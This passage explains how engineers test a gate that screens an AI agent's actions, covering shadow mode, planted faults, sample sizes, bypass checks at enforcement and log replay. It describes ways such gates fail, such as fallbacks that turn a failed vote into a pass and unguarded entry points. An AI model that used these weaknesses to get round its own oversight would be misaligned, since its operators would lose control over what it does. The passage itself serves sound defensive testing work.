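The assembled gate needs its own tests, because testing each validator separately would not reveal that Ericsson's fallbacks can turn a failed vote into a pass. Testing often starts in shadow mode. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends logging actions first, then comparing the gate's unenforced verdicts with existing practice, then enforcing only the rules people understand well.

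Shadow mode can reveal false alarms quickly. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a check for repeated text in a live agent's work flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the check then ran for 26 days without an alarm. If it ran once a day, it could still have a false-alarm rate of about one day in ten. The 26 days also don't show whether the check would catch a real fault, which the developers tested with planted cases. In a very small test of ten cases after the correction, the check still caught all six planted faults and raised no alarm on the four good cases.

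A tester needs about 300 planted cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a gate misses fewer than 1% of a given kind of harmful decision. The cases should also cover the gate's own failures. For Ericsson's design, a tester could submit the emergency shutdown with all validators running, with one switched off, with none available and with no limit defined.

Live traffic can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on updates to robots and similar systems, in which isolated tests found 60% of the detected faults and shadow mode found the other 40%. But a shadow gate never blocks anything, so it cannot show what an agent does after a refusal.

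Switching from shadow mode to enforcement needs its own test. *ZeroGate* (2026) advises operators to try to reach the protected service directly with the agent's credentials, and to stop the gate and confirm that nothing else can carry out the action. At PocketOS, such a test could have revealed the entry point that had no delay. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) warns that a new limit on a running total can count earlier use and start blocking at once. For example, if a firm introduces an $800 daily limit at noon and its agent has already spent $850, every further payment that day fails.

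Engineers can use logs to test a change on past decisions. To replay a verdict, an engineer needs the proposed action, the state of the system, each validator's original answer, and the versions of the rules and models. Ericsson's log would record the score on each dimension, so an operator could recalculate last month's totals with a service weight of 1.4 and list every proposed action that would have lost its vote.

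Replay has limits because the log contains only what happened under the old gate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the log omits work people diverted or rejected earlier, and that a new policy can change what people submit later. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) therefore puts each new policy through tests, shadow mode and a limited period of enforcement. If performance falls, the previous version stays in force or returns.

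The gate needs a new test whenever the agent's model changes, even if the gate stays the same. Suppose the share of harmful proposals falls from 1% to 0.1%. Elkan proves a formula by which a decision that the validator used to rate, correctly, as 50% likely to be harmful should now be rated about 9%. Without that correction, the gate would block too much. The formula assumes that harmful proposals are rarer but otherwise look the same as before. A new model may make different mistakes, so the tester also needs new planted cases based on what the new model does.
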